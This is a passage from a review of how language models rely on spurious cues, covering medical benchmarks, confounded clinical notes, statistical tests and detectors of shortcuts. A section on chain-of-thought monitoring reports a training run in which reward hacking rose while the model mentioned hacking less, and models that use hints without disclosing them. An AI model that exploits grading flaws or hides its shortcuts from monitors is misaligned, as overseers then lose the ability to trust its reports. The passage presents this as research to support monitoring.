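| GPT-OSS 20B | 77.4% | 49.9% | 27.4 | 48% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 84.9% | 57.1% | 27.8 | 24% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 89.6% | 60.7% | 28.9 | 75% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 88.9% | 60.0% | 28.9 | 52% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.6% | 58.9% | 29.7 | 65% |
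| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.5% | 53.4% | 31.2 | 31% |
| Ministral 8B | 72.6% | 41.2% | 31.3 | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 30.1% | 32.6 | 23% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 83.3% | 46.5% | 36.8 | 9% |
| MedGemma 27B | 86.1% | 48.5% | 37.6 | 11% |
| MedGemma 4B | 78.8% | 38.8% | 40.0 | 11% |

The two MedGemma models, which Google trained for medicine, lost the most points when the answer options were removed. On one of the three sets of questions, though, MedGemma 4B lost only 28.4 points, which was the average. The researchers suggest that medical training makes models rely more on the options. But the three models with the largest falls also used only about a tenth as many tokens without the options, so they may have fallen further because they reasoned much less. Among the other nine models, there is no clear link between tokens and the size of the fall, so this explanation is unproven too.

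Several benign explanations account for part of the overall fall. The first is that the model can no longer gain points by guessing. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest at random from four options, its score is k + (1 − k)/4. A score of 82.3% then means k is 76.4%, so the loss of lucky guesses explains about 6 of the 31 points.

Some questions also have no single answer without their options. One begins "In mandibular primary second molar the true statement is", and a dentist could complete that sentence in many ways. Another asks for a tool used in gene editing. The expected answer is CRISPR, so a model that named zinc-finger nucleases would be right but not match the answer key. Both questions come from Indian entrance exams, where average accuracy fell by 35.6 points. It fell by 28.7 points on the American licensing questions, which describe a patient and usually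 leave less room for other answers.

Grading mistakes probably matter less. Claude Sonnet 5 judged whether each free answer matched the key, and a veterinarian who reviewed 50 of its verdicts agreed with 49 and called the other borderline. Free answers are harder to give, and sometimes can't be given in the form the key requires, but the judge seems to have graded them accurately.

Even GPT-5.6 Luna, which lost the least, fell from 94.7% to 76.5% on the American questions when the answer options were removed. An exam score therefore overstates how well a model can answer without options to choose from. It is unknown how much of the fall comes from shortcuts, because anyone finds it easier to recognise an answer than to recall it, and the study has no scores for doctors without the options.

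### Changing the options

Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (June 2026), in *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, tested 21 open models on questions altered to make the usual exam tactics less useful. Most of the questions remained multiple-choice. Some of the original questions listed several statements and offered a few combinations of them as options. In the altered versions, the model had to pick out every true statement itself. In other questions, the researchers replaced the right answer with "None of the answers is correct". The score of the best model, Qwen3.5-122B, fell by 28.4 points on the English versions of the exams and by 31 on the Polish ones.

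Stricter scoring explains some of this. A model that judges each of five statements correctly 90% of the time gets the whole set right only 59% of the time (0.9 to the power of 5). The original options rule out most wrong combinations, so being unsure about one statement matters less.

One small medical model, MediPhi-Instruct, scored 3.8 points higher on the altered Polish questions than on the originals. The researchers traced this to its tendency to choose "None of the answers is correct". A shortcut can therefore raise a model's score on a test meant to expose shortcuts, if the same answer is correct too often.

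The Polish study also included open questions, on which Qwen3.5-122B averaged 63.1%. Overly strict grading is unlikely to explain the low scores, because in a check of 743 answers from four other models, the judge model accepted 270, while doctors accepted only 220.

A doctor can face the same problem when a list of possible diagnoses omits the right one. *Decision and System One Models in Rheumatology* (Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues, October 2026) tested models on 70 descriptions of patients, most of them from published case reports. Each came with 5 to 18 candidate diagnoses that other AI systems had proposed. GPT-6 Sol, on medium reasoning, chose correctly in 76.9% of the 52 cases where the right diagnosis was on the list. It had scored 99.4% on Spanish rheumatology exam questions, though the patient cases were harder and had more options.

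In the other 18 cases, the right diagnosis was not on the list. The researchers added "None of the above" to every list, but GPT-6 Sol didn't choose it in any of these 18 cases. GPT-6 Luna, which they used through an interface that returns a probability for each option, chose it in four. Laya, a small model that scored no better than chance, chose it in nine, but it also chose it in 32 of the 52 cases where the right diagnosis was listed.

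Eighteen cases are too few for a precise error rate, and the prompt asked for the "most likely diagnosis", which encourages a model to name one. But a doctor might phrase the question the same way, and she could not always have spotted a wrong answer from the model's stated confidence. When the right diagnosis was on the list, GPT-6 Sol was correct in all 23 cases where it stated a probability of at least 90%. When the right diagnosis was missing and the models had no way to reject the list, six of the nine model setups gave at least one wrong answer a probability of at least 90%.

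### Recall, reasoning and retrieval

A model can also fail because it does not know a rule, such as which patients qualify for a free vaccine. *AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) separates this from failures to apply a rule. Epstein wrote 142 questions about Australian policy on subsidised medicines, billing, vaccination and similar matters. Between July and October 2026, he asked 28 models to answer each question twice, once from memory and once with the exact clause that contains the rule. He excluded questions unsuited to this comparison and those a model declined to answer from memory, which left 3,398 pairs of answers.

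| From memory | With the rule supplied | Epstein's classification | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Correct | 76.7% |
| Wrong | Right | Recall failure | 20.1% |
| Wrong | Wrong | Reasoning failure | 2.4% |
| Right | Wrong | Distracted by the rule | 0.8% |

The figure for reasoning failures was higher at first because the scoring program required an exact match. It rejected "the entire limb", for example, when the key was "entire_limb". Epstein gave eleven such questions fixed answer options in two rounds, and the second round alone cut reasoning failures from 168 to 77. Some of that drop may have occurred because choosing an answer is easier than writing one. The remaining 2.4% is no larger than ordinary variation, since two identical runs of one model disagreed on 2.8% of results.

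Some reasoning failures were clearly real. Thirteen of the 28 models answered that a rule had no exceptions, even though the text they were given said it applies "unless there are exceptional circumstances". On five vaccination questions where the official guidance makes no recommendation, 82% of the answers from memory still gave one.

The split suggests that retrieval can fix most errors of this kind if the search finds the right clause. In this test, Epstein supplied the clause. When he let ten models search the web in July, all of them improved, scoring between 84% and 95%. This is encouraging because he had written some questions so that the easiest answer to find online was outdated or from another country.

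A search can still return an old rule that looks authoritative. Epstein himself relied on outdated advice when he wrote the answer key for a question about rheumatic fever. He used a 2017 review, but a 2020 guideline had replaced its advice. Nineteen of the 28 models gave the current answer, and their answers were marked wrong until he corrected the key. He is one general practitioner, and nobody has independently reviewed the other keys.

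Retrieval also requires recognising what to look for. Epstein's questions make the relevant topic clear, but a laboratory report may not. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, November 2026) tested ten models on Chinese-language medical tasks. Doctors divided each expected answer into separate points, and a model's score was the share of the available points it earned. All ten models scored at least 0.975 on multiple-choice questions about guidelines, but they scored 0.182 to 0.447 on real laboratory reports, where the task did not state the patient's problem.

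| What the model had to do with a laboratory report | Average score of the ten models |
|---|---|
| Identify the important clinical information | 0.770 |
| Carry out clinical calculations | 0.392 |
| Find the evidence that applies | 0.165 |
| Apply the evidence | 0.366 |
| Recommend what to do | 0.160 |

The models picked out most of the important information but rarely connected it to the right evidence, so they would not have identified which document to look up. However, a model earned points for finding evidence only if it stated the rule and named a source. In a separate check on two models, longer answers also earned higher scores. A brief answer with sensible advice could score poorly, so the scores don't measure how often the models made harmful errors. Zhao and colleagues also caution that the guideline questions used a different format, so difficulty alone can't explain the gap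 between scores on those questions and on the laboratory reports.

### Outdated and foreign advice

When a model doesn't know the current local rule, it may give an older rule or one from another country. Epstein classified 153 of the wrong answers from the July tests by likely source. Of these, 66% gave a former Australian rule, 22% gave another country's rule and 12% gave something that no known rule contains. He could not classify another 418, so these shares may not represent all the errors. On one question about a vaccine for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander adults, all 28 models answered incorrectly from memory, 25 of them with the previous recommendation, but all 28 answered correctly when given the current text.

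Ranjbar Kalahroodi and colleagues describe a similar error on a question about a 13-year-old bitten by a dog. Iranian children usually have their last routine tetanus vaccination at six, so the Iranian protocol calls for both a booster and tetanus antibodies. A model chose both when the question was in Persian, but only the booster, as Western guidelines often recommend, when it was in English. The language of a question doesn't reliably show where the patient lives, so the model may have used it as a spurious cue. But translation can also change a question's meaning, and one example isn't enough to tell which explains the different answers.

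A larger test of outdated knowledge is weaker evidence than it appears from its headline numbers. *Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) presents MedChangeQA, a dataset of 512 questions on which Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, had changed its verdict. In 2011, for example, Cochrane's reviewers found too little evidence to say whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children. By 2019 they had concluded that the drugs may help a little. Eight models released between August 2023 and January 2025 gave the old verdict 32.0% to 40.6% of the time.

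The three possible verdicts were supported, refuted and not enough information, so a model choosing at random would give the old one about 33% of the time. Six models' answers matched the old verdicts slightly better than the new ones, but the answers of Llama 3.3 and OLMo 2 matched the new ones better. The models' knowledge of these questions was generally poor, and the results do not clearly show a strong preference for outdated advice.

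The training data could plausibly explain such a preference. Vladika and colleagues searched the text used to train OLMo 2 and found that older Cochrane reviews appeared more often than recent ones, because websites and other papers had had more time to mention them. As with other facts, a model may more easily recall the version that appeared more often in its training data. Most of the new verdicts dated from before 2023, so the models' training data was recent enough to include them.

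### Drinking, smoking and drug use

Models also make errors when the correct information is already in the prompt. Sakib, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlations and Beyond*, had models read the part of a hospital note that describes a patient's habits and report whether it recorded past or current drug use. Among patients with no recorded drug use, Llama 3.1 70B wrongly reported drug use for 66.2% of those who drank alcohol and 28.8% of the others. It made the same error for 61.1% of smokers and 29.8% of the others.

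The task was to report what the note recorded about this patient. Drinking is not evidence that the note recorded drug use, though people who drink or smoke may well be more likely to use drugs. A false record can also reach other doctors and affect how they treat the patient.

When the researchers deleted the mentions of alcohol, the error rate among drinkers fell from 66.2% to 55.2%, which shows that the words themselves misled the model. But deleting them removed less than a third of the gap between drinkers and the other patients, so something else in the drinkers' notes, perhaps a mention of smoking, must also have contributed.

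Better prompts reduced the errors, but most of them did little about the gap.

| Prompt given to Llama 3.1 70B | Wrongly reported drug use, drinkers | Wrongly reported drug use, others | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 66.2% | 28.8% | 37.4 |
| Three examples | 48.3% | 11.7% | 36.6 |
| Up to eight examples | 45.5% | 10.8% | 34.7 |
| Warning not to infer one habit from another | 40.7% | 5.4% | 35.3 |
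| Step-by-step reasoning | 33.8% | 6.8% | 27.0 |

Even when warned about this exact mistake, the model still made it for two in five drinkers. Most of the improvement came from fewer false reports in general, so a team that looked only at the average could easily think the warning had fixed the bias. Fine-tuning on similar notes narrowed the gap more, from 35.7 to 20.3 points in Llama 3.1 8B.

Medical training did not prevent this error either. Given three examples, Llama3-Med42-70B, a version of Llama adapted for medicine, wrongly reported drug use for 66.9% of drinkers and 16.2% of the others. Llama 3.1 70B also made the error more often for male drinkers (71.2%) than for female drinkers (53.7%). Sakib and colleagues describe this difference as consistent across models, but Qwen-72B made the error more often for women who drank than for men who drank. All these models date from 2024 or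 earlier, and the study tested no commercial models, so the rates may be lower today.

### When people use the models

An exam also leaves out the person who uses the model. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) analyses a randomised trial by Bean and colleagues (2026). Models given complete case descriptions written by doctors identified the medical condition 95% of the time. People who discussed the cases with the models and then gave their own answers identified it 34% of the time, no better than people without a model. For the decision about what to do next, such as going to hospital or managing at home, the models alone were right 56% of the time and people using them 44%.

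Raman and colleagues divided the fall from 95% to 34% into three steps:

- When users described the case in their own words in a single message, the models' accuracy was 83%, a loss of 12 points.
- When the information came out over a conversation, it was 64%, a loss of another 19 points.
- When the users made the final decision, accuracy was 34%, a loss of another 30 points.

The sizes of the first two losses depend on the order of the changes, so they are only rough estimates. A better benchmark could measure both by using realistic messages and longer conversations. The third loss appears only when real people decide whether to follow the advice, so no exam for models can measure it.

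These losses do not necessarily come from spurious biases. A user may leave out an important symptom or ignore a correct suggestion, and making the model less prone to shortcuts would fix neither problem. The trial shows that high scores on written cases did not carry over to people using the models. It does not show whether a model with a higher exam score would help them more, because that would require comparing many models in the same setting.

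Professional users can also gain less than they think. Raman and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Abaluck and colleagues of health workers who test patients for conditions such as malaria. The model's suggestions led the workers to reconsider their tests and diagnoses, and they thought more highly of the notes written with its help. But they became no better at testing the patients who needed it. A clinic that asked only for the workers' opinions would have concluded that the model was helping.

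## How can a practitioner detect a spurious bias before deployment?

A practitioner can find many spurious biases by changing the input and checking whether the answer changes, without access to the model's internals. A sensible order is to list the plausible cues, test the model on incomplete inputs, build contrast pairs, split the results by subgroup, repeat the runs, and finish by testing on data from the setting where the model will be used. The early steps take little effort and narrow what the later ones must cover.

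### Finding candidate cues

If a company wants a model to sort complaints into refunds and deliveries, someone who knows the work can start by listing features that should not affect the category, such as the customer's name, the length of the message and the system it came from. The list can also include features known to affect language models, such as the order of the categories in the prompt. If the company has labelled complaints, a program can count how often each word or tag occurs with each category, and the z test of Gardner and colleagues can identify links that are too strong to explain by chance. The resulting list contains cues that a model could use, but it doesn't show whether this model uses them, and it leaves out any that nobody thought of.

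A partial-input test gives the model only part of what it should need. The company might delete the complaint itself, keep the subject line and formatting, and compare the model's accuracy with that of always choosing the most common category. If 70% of complaints are about refunds, 72% accuracy is little evidence that the model can predict the category from what remains. Accuracy far above the baseline shows that it can, so high accuracy on the full test set is poor evidence that the model can read a complaint.

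A model that scores well with part of the input hidden may not use the same cue when it has the full text, so good scores on sentences without nouns did not show that models normally depend on such cues. A low score does not rule out a shortcut either. Word overlap is a relation between two sentences, so a test that hides one of them also hides the overlap, and would have missed the shortcut that made BERT fail on HANS.

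### Contrast pairs

Contrast pairs test whether a cue changes the answer. The company needs some edits that shouldn't change the category, such as adding or removing a stray HTML tag, and others that should, such as replacing "I want my money back" with "I want my parcel". It needs both because a model that always answers "refund" passes every test of the first kind, just as a model that always recommends driving answers the car wash question correctly. The five-version prompt test by Shaib and colleagues and TrapQA's paired questions about scientists are more elaborate uses of contrast pairs.

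Each edit also needs a control, an edit of similar size that doesn't change the cue. In the tests of meaningless text, adding ten tokens of invented words was enough to change some answers, so a model might react to the tag only because it is extra text.

Suppose the company takes 400 complaints and moves the tag so that it points to the wrong category each time. Accuracy falls from 92% to 80%. The pairs divide as follows:

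| | Right after the edit | Wrong after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Right before the edit | 308 | 60 |
| Wrong before the edit | 12 | 20 |

McNemar's test, the standard test for paired results like these, uses only the 72 pairs in which the model went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. If the tag made no difference, changes in the two directions would be about equally common. With b pairs right only before the edit and c right only after it, the statistic is

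(b − c)² / (b + c) = (60 − 12)² / 72 = 32.

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time, and a value of 32 or more less than once in ten million. The 95% confidence interval for the drop in accuracy runs from about 8 to 16 percentage points. The statistic grows in proportion to the number of pairs, so the same percentages on only 40 pairs would give 3.2, which is too small to rule out chance.

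The calculation assumes that the pairs are independent. Counting twenty variants of each of twenty complaints as 400 separate tests would be a mistake, one that Długosz and colleagues found in earlier work on arithmetic problems. The company also made the tag misleading in every pair, so the 12-point fall doesn't predict how much accuracy will fall in deployment. If the tag is misleading in 5% of real complaints, a 12-point fall on those complaints would lower overall accuracy by 0.6 points.

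### Subgroups, repeat runs and local data

The company can find where errors fall by grouping test cases by category and by whether each cue is present. One cue and two categories give four groups, and the model usually does worst on a group in which the cue is present but points to the wrong category. The score on the worst group, called worst-group accuracy, is often imprecise because such groups are small. If a model gets 16 of 20 cases right, its true accuracy could plausibly be between 58% and 92%. When there are many groups, the lowest score is also partly due to bad luck, which the company can correct for by splitting the data in half, as in the tests of meaningless text.

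Good results on one spurious cue are weak evidence of how a model will handle another. Ravuru and Srivastava found that RoBERTa handled misleading word overlap much better than BERT, scoring 74% on HANS against BERT's 52%. But on toxic comments, where the groups depend on which demographic identity a comment mentions, RoBERTa's worst-group accuracy was 56% and BERT's was 59%.

The company can run the same inputs several times, at the settings it plans to use, to separate random errors from consistent ones. Consistent errors suggest a spurious bias or a false belief, but repeat runs cannot show that a consistent answer is right. In the example above, running the unedited complaints twice would show how many of the 72 changes might have happened without any edit. The instability and worst-tail measures used for meaningless text make this comparison for each question.

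The last test runs the model on a random sample of recent cases from the setting where it will be used, with the same prompt, documents and configuration it will have there. People who know the job should supply the correct answers without seeing the model's. This test gives the best estimate of how often the model will fail at its task, though it seldom shows why.

A model with a perfect test result can still make errors after deployment. If it makes no errors in n test cases, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence (a rule of thumb called the rule of three). For 300 cases, that is 1%. A model with a 1% error rate would get through all 300 without an error about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.049). Ruling out an error rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases without an error.

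The rule gives a much weaker guarantee for small groups. If a chef's name appears in 2% of reviews, a random sample of 300 contains about six that mention him. Even if the model gets all six right, its error rate on such reviews could still be nearly 40%. The sample therefore needs extra cases from any group that the earlier steps flagged. To estimate the overall error rate, the company then has to weight those cases down to their real share.

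### Automating the search with UNMASK

UNMASK, which Ravuru and Srivastava published in August 2026, automates much of this work for classifiers, the models that assign each text to one of a fixed set of labels. It proceeds in five steps:

1. A language model reads batches of training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any text, such as a check for "no" or "never" in the hypothesis.
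2. A second model checks whether the code matches the description, and the first model repairs any mistakes. The program then removes duplicates, including patterns that pick out nearly the same examples.
3. The program runs every pattern on the labelled data. It keeps those that go with a label more often than chance allows, after correcting for the number of tests, and only if the link appears again in a separate part of the data.
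4. The program finds examples in which a pattern is present but the correct label is not the one the pattern points to. If the classifier still predicts the pattern's label unusually often, the pattern goes on to the last step.
5. GPT-4o makes a small edit that removes the pattern and keeps the correct label. The code confirms that the pattern has gone, and Qwen3-32B checks that the label still fits. If an edit fails either check, GPT-4o tries again with comments on what went wrong.

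The measure of reliance is the average change in the probability that the classifier gives to the pattern's label:

Δp = p(label | edited text) − p(label | original text).

If this probability falls by more than a few points, the classifier was using the pattern. Step 3 alone cannot establish this, because a classifier does not always use the links in its training data. The classifiers trained on MNLI did not use some of the strongest links in theirs.

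UNMASK used 5,000 MNLI examples to recover cues that researchers had earlier found by hand, including three forms of word overlap, negation and the length of the hypothesis. On toxic comments it produced ten patterns, six of which contained words for demographic groups. Those patterns covered six of the eight groups that people had labelled in the dataset, missing "male" and "female". A simpler search for the single words most closely linked to the label returned only insults and found none of the eight groups.

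Ravuru and Srivastava also ran a check on film reviews, where their method should find nothing wrong. It found patterns that multiplied the odds of a label by about five on average, but none of the 13 that occurred often enough to test had a significant effect on BERT. They count this as a success because words of praise are central to the task. The result may show less than they claim, because an edit that must keep a review positive will often replace one word of praise with another, so a classifier that relies on such words in general would also pass the check.

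The method cannot find cues that a line of code cannot express, such as tone or topic. In one part of the preference data, none of the 95 candidate patterns survived the statistical tests, so that part may have no cues or only cues that code cannot express. When several patterns occur in the same text, GPT-4o usually removes them together, so the measured effect is an upper limit on the effect of each one. In a stricter test on toxic comments, which removed one pattern at a time, BERT relied on nine patterns instead of ten.

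BERT and RoBERTa are small models from before 2020, and Ravuru and Srivastava did not apply the causal test to any current general-purpose model. A company whose model returns only text could still use the patterns and the edits, and count how many answers change instead of measuring changes in probability.

### Confidence and agreement

A company that skips this work and has people review only the answers the model seems unsure about misses errors caused by spurious correlations. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) show why in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*. They invented 20,000 people with six facts each, such as a birth city and an employer, and trained small models on texts about some of them. They used a number, ρ, to set how often a person's surname determined a fact, and otherwise chose the fact at random.

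They then tried to detect false answers from the model's probabilities, from its attention (how it weighs different parts of the text) and with a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity. Some methods worked well when surnames carried no information, but all became much worse as ρ rose, and most had failed at 0.9. Training the models to say "I don't know" about unfamiliar people also worked less well as the link grew stronger. The models refused less often and recalled fewer facts about the people they did know. Increasing model size from 100 million to 1 billion parameters did not help.

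Suppose there are 100 cities, and a person's surname determines their birth city 90% of the time. If surnames were unrelated to birth cities, a model asked about someone absent from its training data would have at best a 1% chance of guessing correctly, and its low confidence would show that it was guessing. With the correlation, the model is about 90% confident in its guess for every such person, and it is right about 90% of the time. It is just as confident when it is wrong, so no confidence threshold can separate the errors from the correct guesses. Asking again will usually produce the same wrong city.

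Wang and colleagues make a similar argument using a simplified mathematical model. They argue that a language model that generalises well has to learn such links and then applies them to people who were not in its training data. A model that only memorised its training examples would have low confidence in its answers about everyone else, which would make its errors easy to catch, but it would be nearly useless for anything new.

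Researchers tested existing models on questions from SimpleQA and measured how often the things named in a question appear in the same Wikipedia articles as the things named in the model's answer. When this overlap was greater, GPT-5, DeepSeek V3 and two smaller open models rated their own confidence higher and repeated the same answer more often. The researchers could also run the other detectors on the two smaller open models, and most of these detectors barely beat chance where the overlap was greatest.

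The overlap is a rough measure of spurious correlation, since correct answers also tend to share articles with their questions. Rising confidence is not a fault in itself, so the detectors' declining performance is the stronger evidence. Uncertainty is still useful for catching random errors and gaps in the model's knowledge, but a company that sends uncertain answers to a reviewer should also send a random sample of the confident ones.

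### Written reasoning as evidence

Practitioners can look for signs of a shortcut in the steps that a reasoning model writes out, often called its chain of thought, but Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that nobody should rely on these steps without further tests. They estimate that 217 of 1,000 recent papers on the technique depended on the written steps accurately describing how the model reached its answer. Among the medical papers, 14 of 35 did.

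One test is to put a hint in the prompt, such as "the answer is C", and check whether the model uses it and whether its response mentions it. Barez and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In another study, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which had no special training in reasoning. DeepSeek-R1's two figures suggest that results depend on the test as well as the model. These models are also old. Barez and colleagues mention a warning that hint tests can exaggerate the problem.

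Running the test on the model the company plans to use makes more sense than relying on published rates. If the model often follows a hint without mentioning it, its written reasoning leaves out influences that matter, and even a model that usually mentions the hint may leave out others. Some omissions can't be detected from the text. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by drawing on stored results for similar sums, but when it was asked how, the explanation it generated was the digit-carrying method taught in schools. Researchers found the mismatch only by tracing the model's internal activity.

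Even when a model's reasoning looks honest, it is hard to tell which steps affected the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) measured how much each step mattered by restarting small Qwen3 models from that point 50 times and counting how often they reached the same final answer. In one geometry problem, a sentence about a possible error in the problem setup changed nothing, while a similar sentence about the coordinates of one point raised the chance of the final answer from about 52% to 94%. Language models that read the reasoning picked out the important steps better than a simple baseline, but fell far short of the best achievable score. Training a model to do this helped a lot when the final answer was wrong but much less when it was right, so a correct answer reached by a shortcut is especially hard to recognise by reading.

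Training can also make the reasoning less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not used for any product, that put pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning (results quoted in Cheng, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026). Signs of reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task, rose by 26% during training, while words related to hacking became 61% less frequent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before. A monitor that searched for such words would have shown an improvement even though the model was cheating more.

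When a model cannot solve a problem without intermediate steps, the steps it writes are part of the computation, and reading them has exposed reward hacking in practice. Barez and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend that developers keep using written reasoning for monitoring. If a model writes "the customer's name suggests a refund", a practitioner has good reason to test whether names affect its output, but reasoning that never mentions names is only weak evidence that they have no effect.

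### Removing keywords and watching for early answers

Two newer detectors look for signs of a shortcut inside the model. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) builds on the key-and-task model of Hu and colleagues. In its example, the model must choose whether Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart is the musician who recorded for Warner Bros. but did not play with the All-Stars. Clapton played with the All-Stars, so the answer is Stewart, but the model chooses Clapton, perhaps because it links him more strongly with Warner Bros.

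The detector blanks out each keyword in turn and measures how far the model's preference between the two names shifts. It then removes an influential keyword and repeats the measurements on the rest. Right answers depended on single keywords about as much as wrong ones, so a large shift does not by itself indicate an error. Right and wrong answers should differ in what happens after the removal. If "Warner Bros." caused a wrong answer, removing it should shift the model's preference towards Stewart, because the other clue then has more influence. If "All-Stars" caused a right answer, removing it should leave the model with no clear preference. A classifier trained on examples of right and wrong answers learns to distinguish these patterns.

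The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B. Each score is the probability that the detector rates a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The first column of scores is for the full version of the keyword detector. Each of the other columns shows the best of several methods.

| Questions | Removing keywords | Internal activity | Uncertainty | Checking against documents |
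|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar scientists, facts known to the model | 0.910 | 0.730 | 0.593 | 0.926 |
| Similar scientists, all questions | 0.794 | 0.657 | 0.580 | 0.987 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.949 | 0.873 | 0.747 | 0.823 |
| Reading and counting (DROP) | 0.919 | 0.869 | 0.765 | 0.604 |
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 0.747 | 0.806 | 0.790 | 0.558 |

The document check had both scientists' full profiles and did best on those questions, as in the comparison by Hu and colleagues. The keyword detector also scored 0.931 without retraining on similar questions about athletes, musicians and buildings, so it had not merely memorised facts about scientists.

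Tong and colleagues explain the differences by sorting errors into four kinds. A model may not have learned the fact, it may have learned a false one, a cue may distract it from a fact it has learned, or it may switch between lines of reasoning. Measuring uncertainty suits the last kind, checking documents suits false facts, and removing keywords should work best for distraction. Their figures only partly fit this explanation. By their labels, distraction caused 11% of the errors on TriviaQA, where the detector did best, and 47% on GSM8K, where it did worst. They suggest that distractions in arithmetic are spread over many steps, which could explain the low score. The high score on TriviaQA suggests that the detector also responds to something other than distraction.

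Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, use confidence in a different way. Their detector, ConfLens, looks at when a model becomes confident. It interrupts the reasoning after each step, forces the model to begin its answer, and calculates

confidence = Σ p log p,

where the sum covers every possible next token and p is its probability. The result is 0 when the model is certain and becomes more negative as the probabilities spread out. A model that works the problem out should become confident gradually, while one that has taken the answer from a hint should be confident almost from the start.

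The tests of ConfLens used three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. In some prompts, a "Stanford professor" gave the answer. In other tests, the models had learned during training to use a hidden cue, such as a question number that equalled the answer, or a flaw in the grading, which accepted any number divisible by 5. In tests with a hint, an answer counted as a shortcut if it was right with the hint and wrong without it. On the scale used in the table, ConfLens scored 0.78 to 0.95 on mathematics and 0.64 to 0.77 on questions about computer code.

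GPT-4o, which only read the written reasoning, detected shortcuts much less accurately than ConfLens. On mathematics, ConfLens had an F1 score of 0.73 to 0.95, compared with 0.59 to 0.66 for GPT-4o. The F1 score is high only if a detector finds most of the shortcuts and raises few false alarms. On code, GPT-4o scored as low as 0.22. Asking the models whether their own answers would pass worked even less well. They often reported less confidence when they had taken a shortcut, although their probabilities showed that they had settled on an answer early.

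A model may also answer early because the question is easy. Zhang and colleagues kept only challenging mathematics problems, so their results do not show how often easy problems would cause false alarms. False alarms could be common, since Du and colleagues found that fewer responses to easier problem sets contained a step that changed the likely answer.

Neither detector works with a service that returns only text, because both need the model's probabilities and the keyword method also has to alter the model's internal representation of the text. Both also need examples of known errors. Tong and colleagues trained their classifier on answers already marked right or wrong, and Zhang and colleagues chose the threshold for their F1 scores using examples of shortcuts they had created themselves. A company that does not yet know which shortcut its model takes has no such examples, so contrast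 pairs are the more practical way to start.

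## When should a language model not be used?

In 2023, *Harnessing the Power of LLMs in Practice* advised against using general language models for narrow tasks with plenty of labelled examples, such as sorting texts into fixed categories. A smaller model fine-tuned on those examples was usually more accurate, as well as faster and cheaper. The guide also warned against using general models for tasks that contradict what they have learned about the world. For instance, in a test that redefined a common mathematical symbol, large models kept to the usual meaning and did worse than random guessing.

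The guide's advice was to use general models when labelled examples are scarce or when the texts in use differ from the training data. Newer models handle redefined symbols and altered puzzles better, but still not reliably. The advice about narrow tasks is still good, but it now has more exceptions.

### Small fine-tuned models

In *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, Šuppa and Kopčan (2026) tested how often a prompt can replace a method built for one task. They replaced the methods in 24 research papers from 2024 to 2026 with Jev, a typed decision model from the company TypeSafe. Such a model takes an input and a question with fixed options, and returns a probability for each option rather than text, without any training on the task. Jev beat the published method or came within 0.5 points of it on 12 of 46 English test sets.

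Jev matched the published method on all eight test sets where that method had not learned from the dataset's own labels, but on only 4 of the 38 where it had. Jev matched it on five of the six tasks with two labels, and on none of the five with more than 300 labels. These shares don't apply to tasks in general, because the researchers picked 15 of the 24 papers as likely hard cases.

By the researchers' own classification, the most common cause of a shortfall was a rule that the annotators followed but the label's name did not state. In one dataset of hateful posts, "Incitement to Violence" also covers posts that promote hate groups. Annotators gave this label to 150 test posts, and Jev gave it to 85. Stating such rules in the prompts raised scores by only 2.5 points on average, so unstated rules probably don't fully explain the shortfalls.

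A company's categories can have such rules too. Its staff may file every message about a damaged parcel under "refunds", even when the customer wants a replacement. A reader couldn't infer this rule from the category's name, but might from a few hundred labelled messages.

Comparisons of this kind favour the fine-tuned model, because its training and test examples come from the same dataset. It can learn the annotators' accidental habits along with their rules, and both raise its score. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026) shows how much the source of the labels matters. Small models fine-tuned on a different dataset did clearly worse than the leading models, which had no training on the task. Fine-tuned models clearly did better on the dataset that supplied the most training examples, 24,802 texts.

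The number of labeled examples that makes fine-tuning worthwhile depends on the task. Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, trained DeBERTa, a small model similar to BERT, on growing sets of examples. It overtook Jev on hate speech with 100 to 250 labeled examples. On requests to a home assistant it needed 2,500 to 5,000, and on another set of requests it did not clearly overtake Jev even with all 14,939. *Detecting Churn Intent in Customer Chatbots* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which fine-tuned models needed about 100 examples on average to match prompted models, but sometimes thousands to outperform them on tasks with two possible labels.

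Šuppa and Kopčan also measured how much 500 labelled training examples helped in 13 comparisons where Jev with a prompt alone had fallen short of the published method. They used an additional validation set to choose between versions. The third column gives the median share of the gap that each approach closed.

| Approach | Typical cost | Gap closed | Reached the published method |
|---|---|---|---|
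| Adjusting Jev's probabilities | $0.04 | 23% | 0 of 13 |
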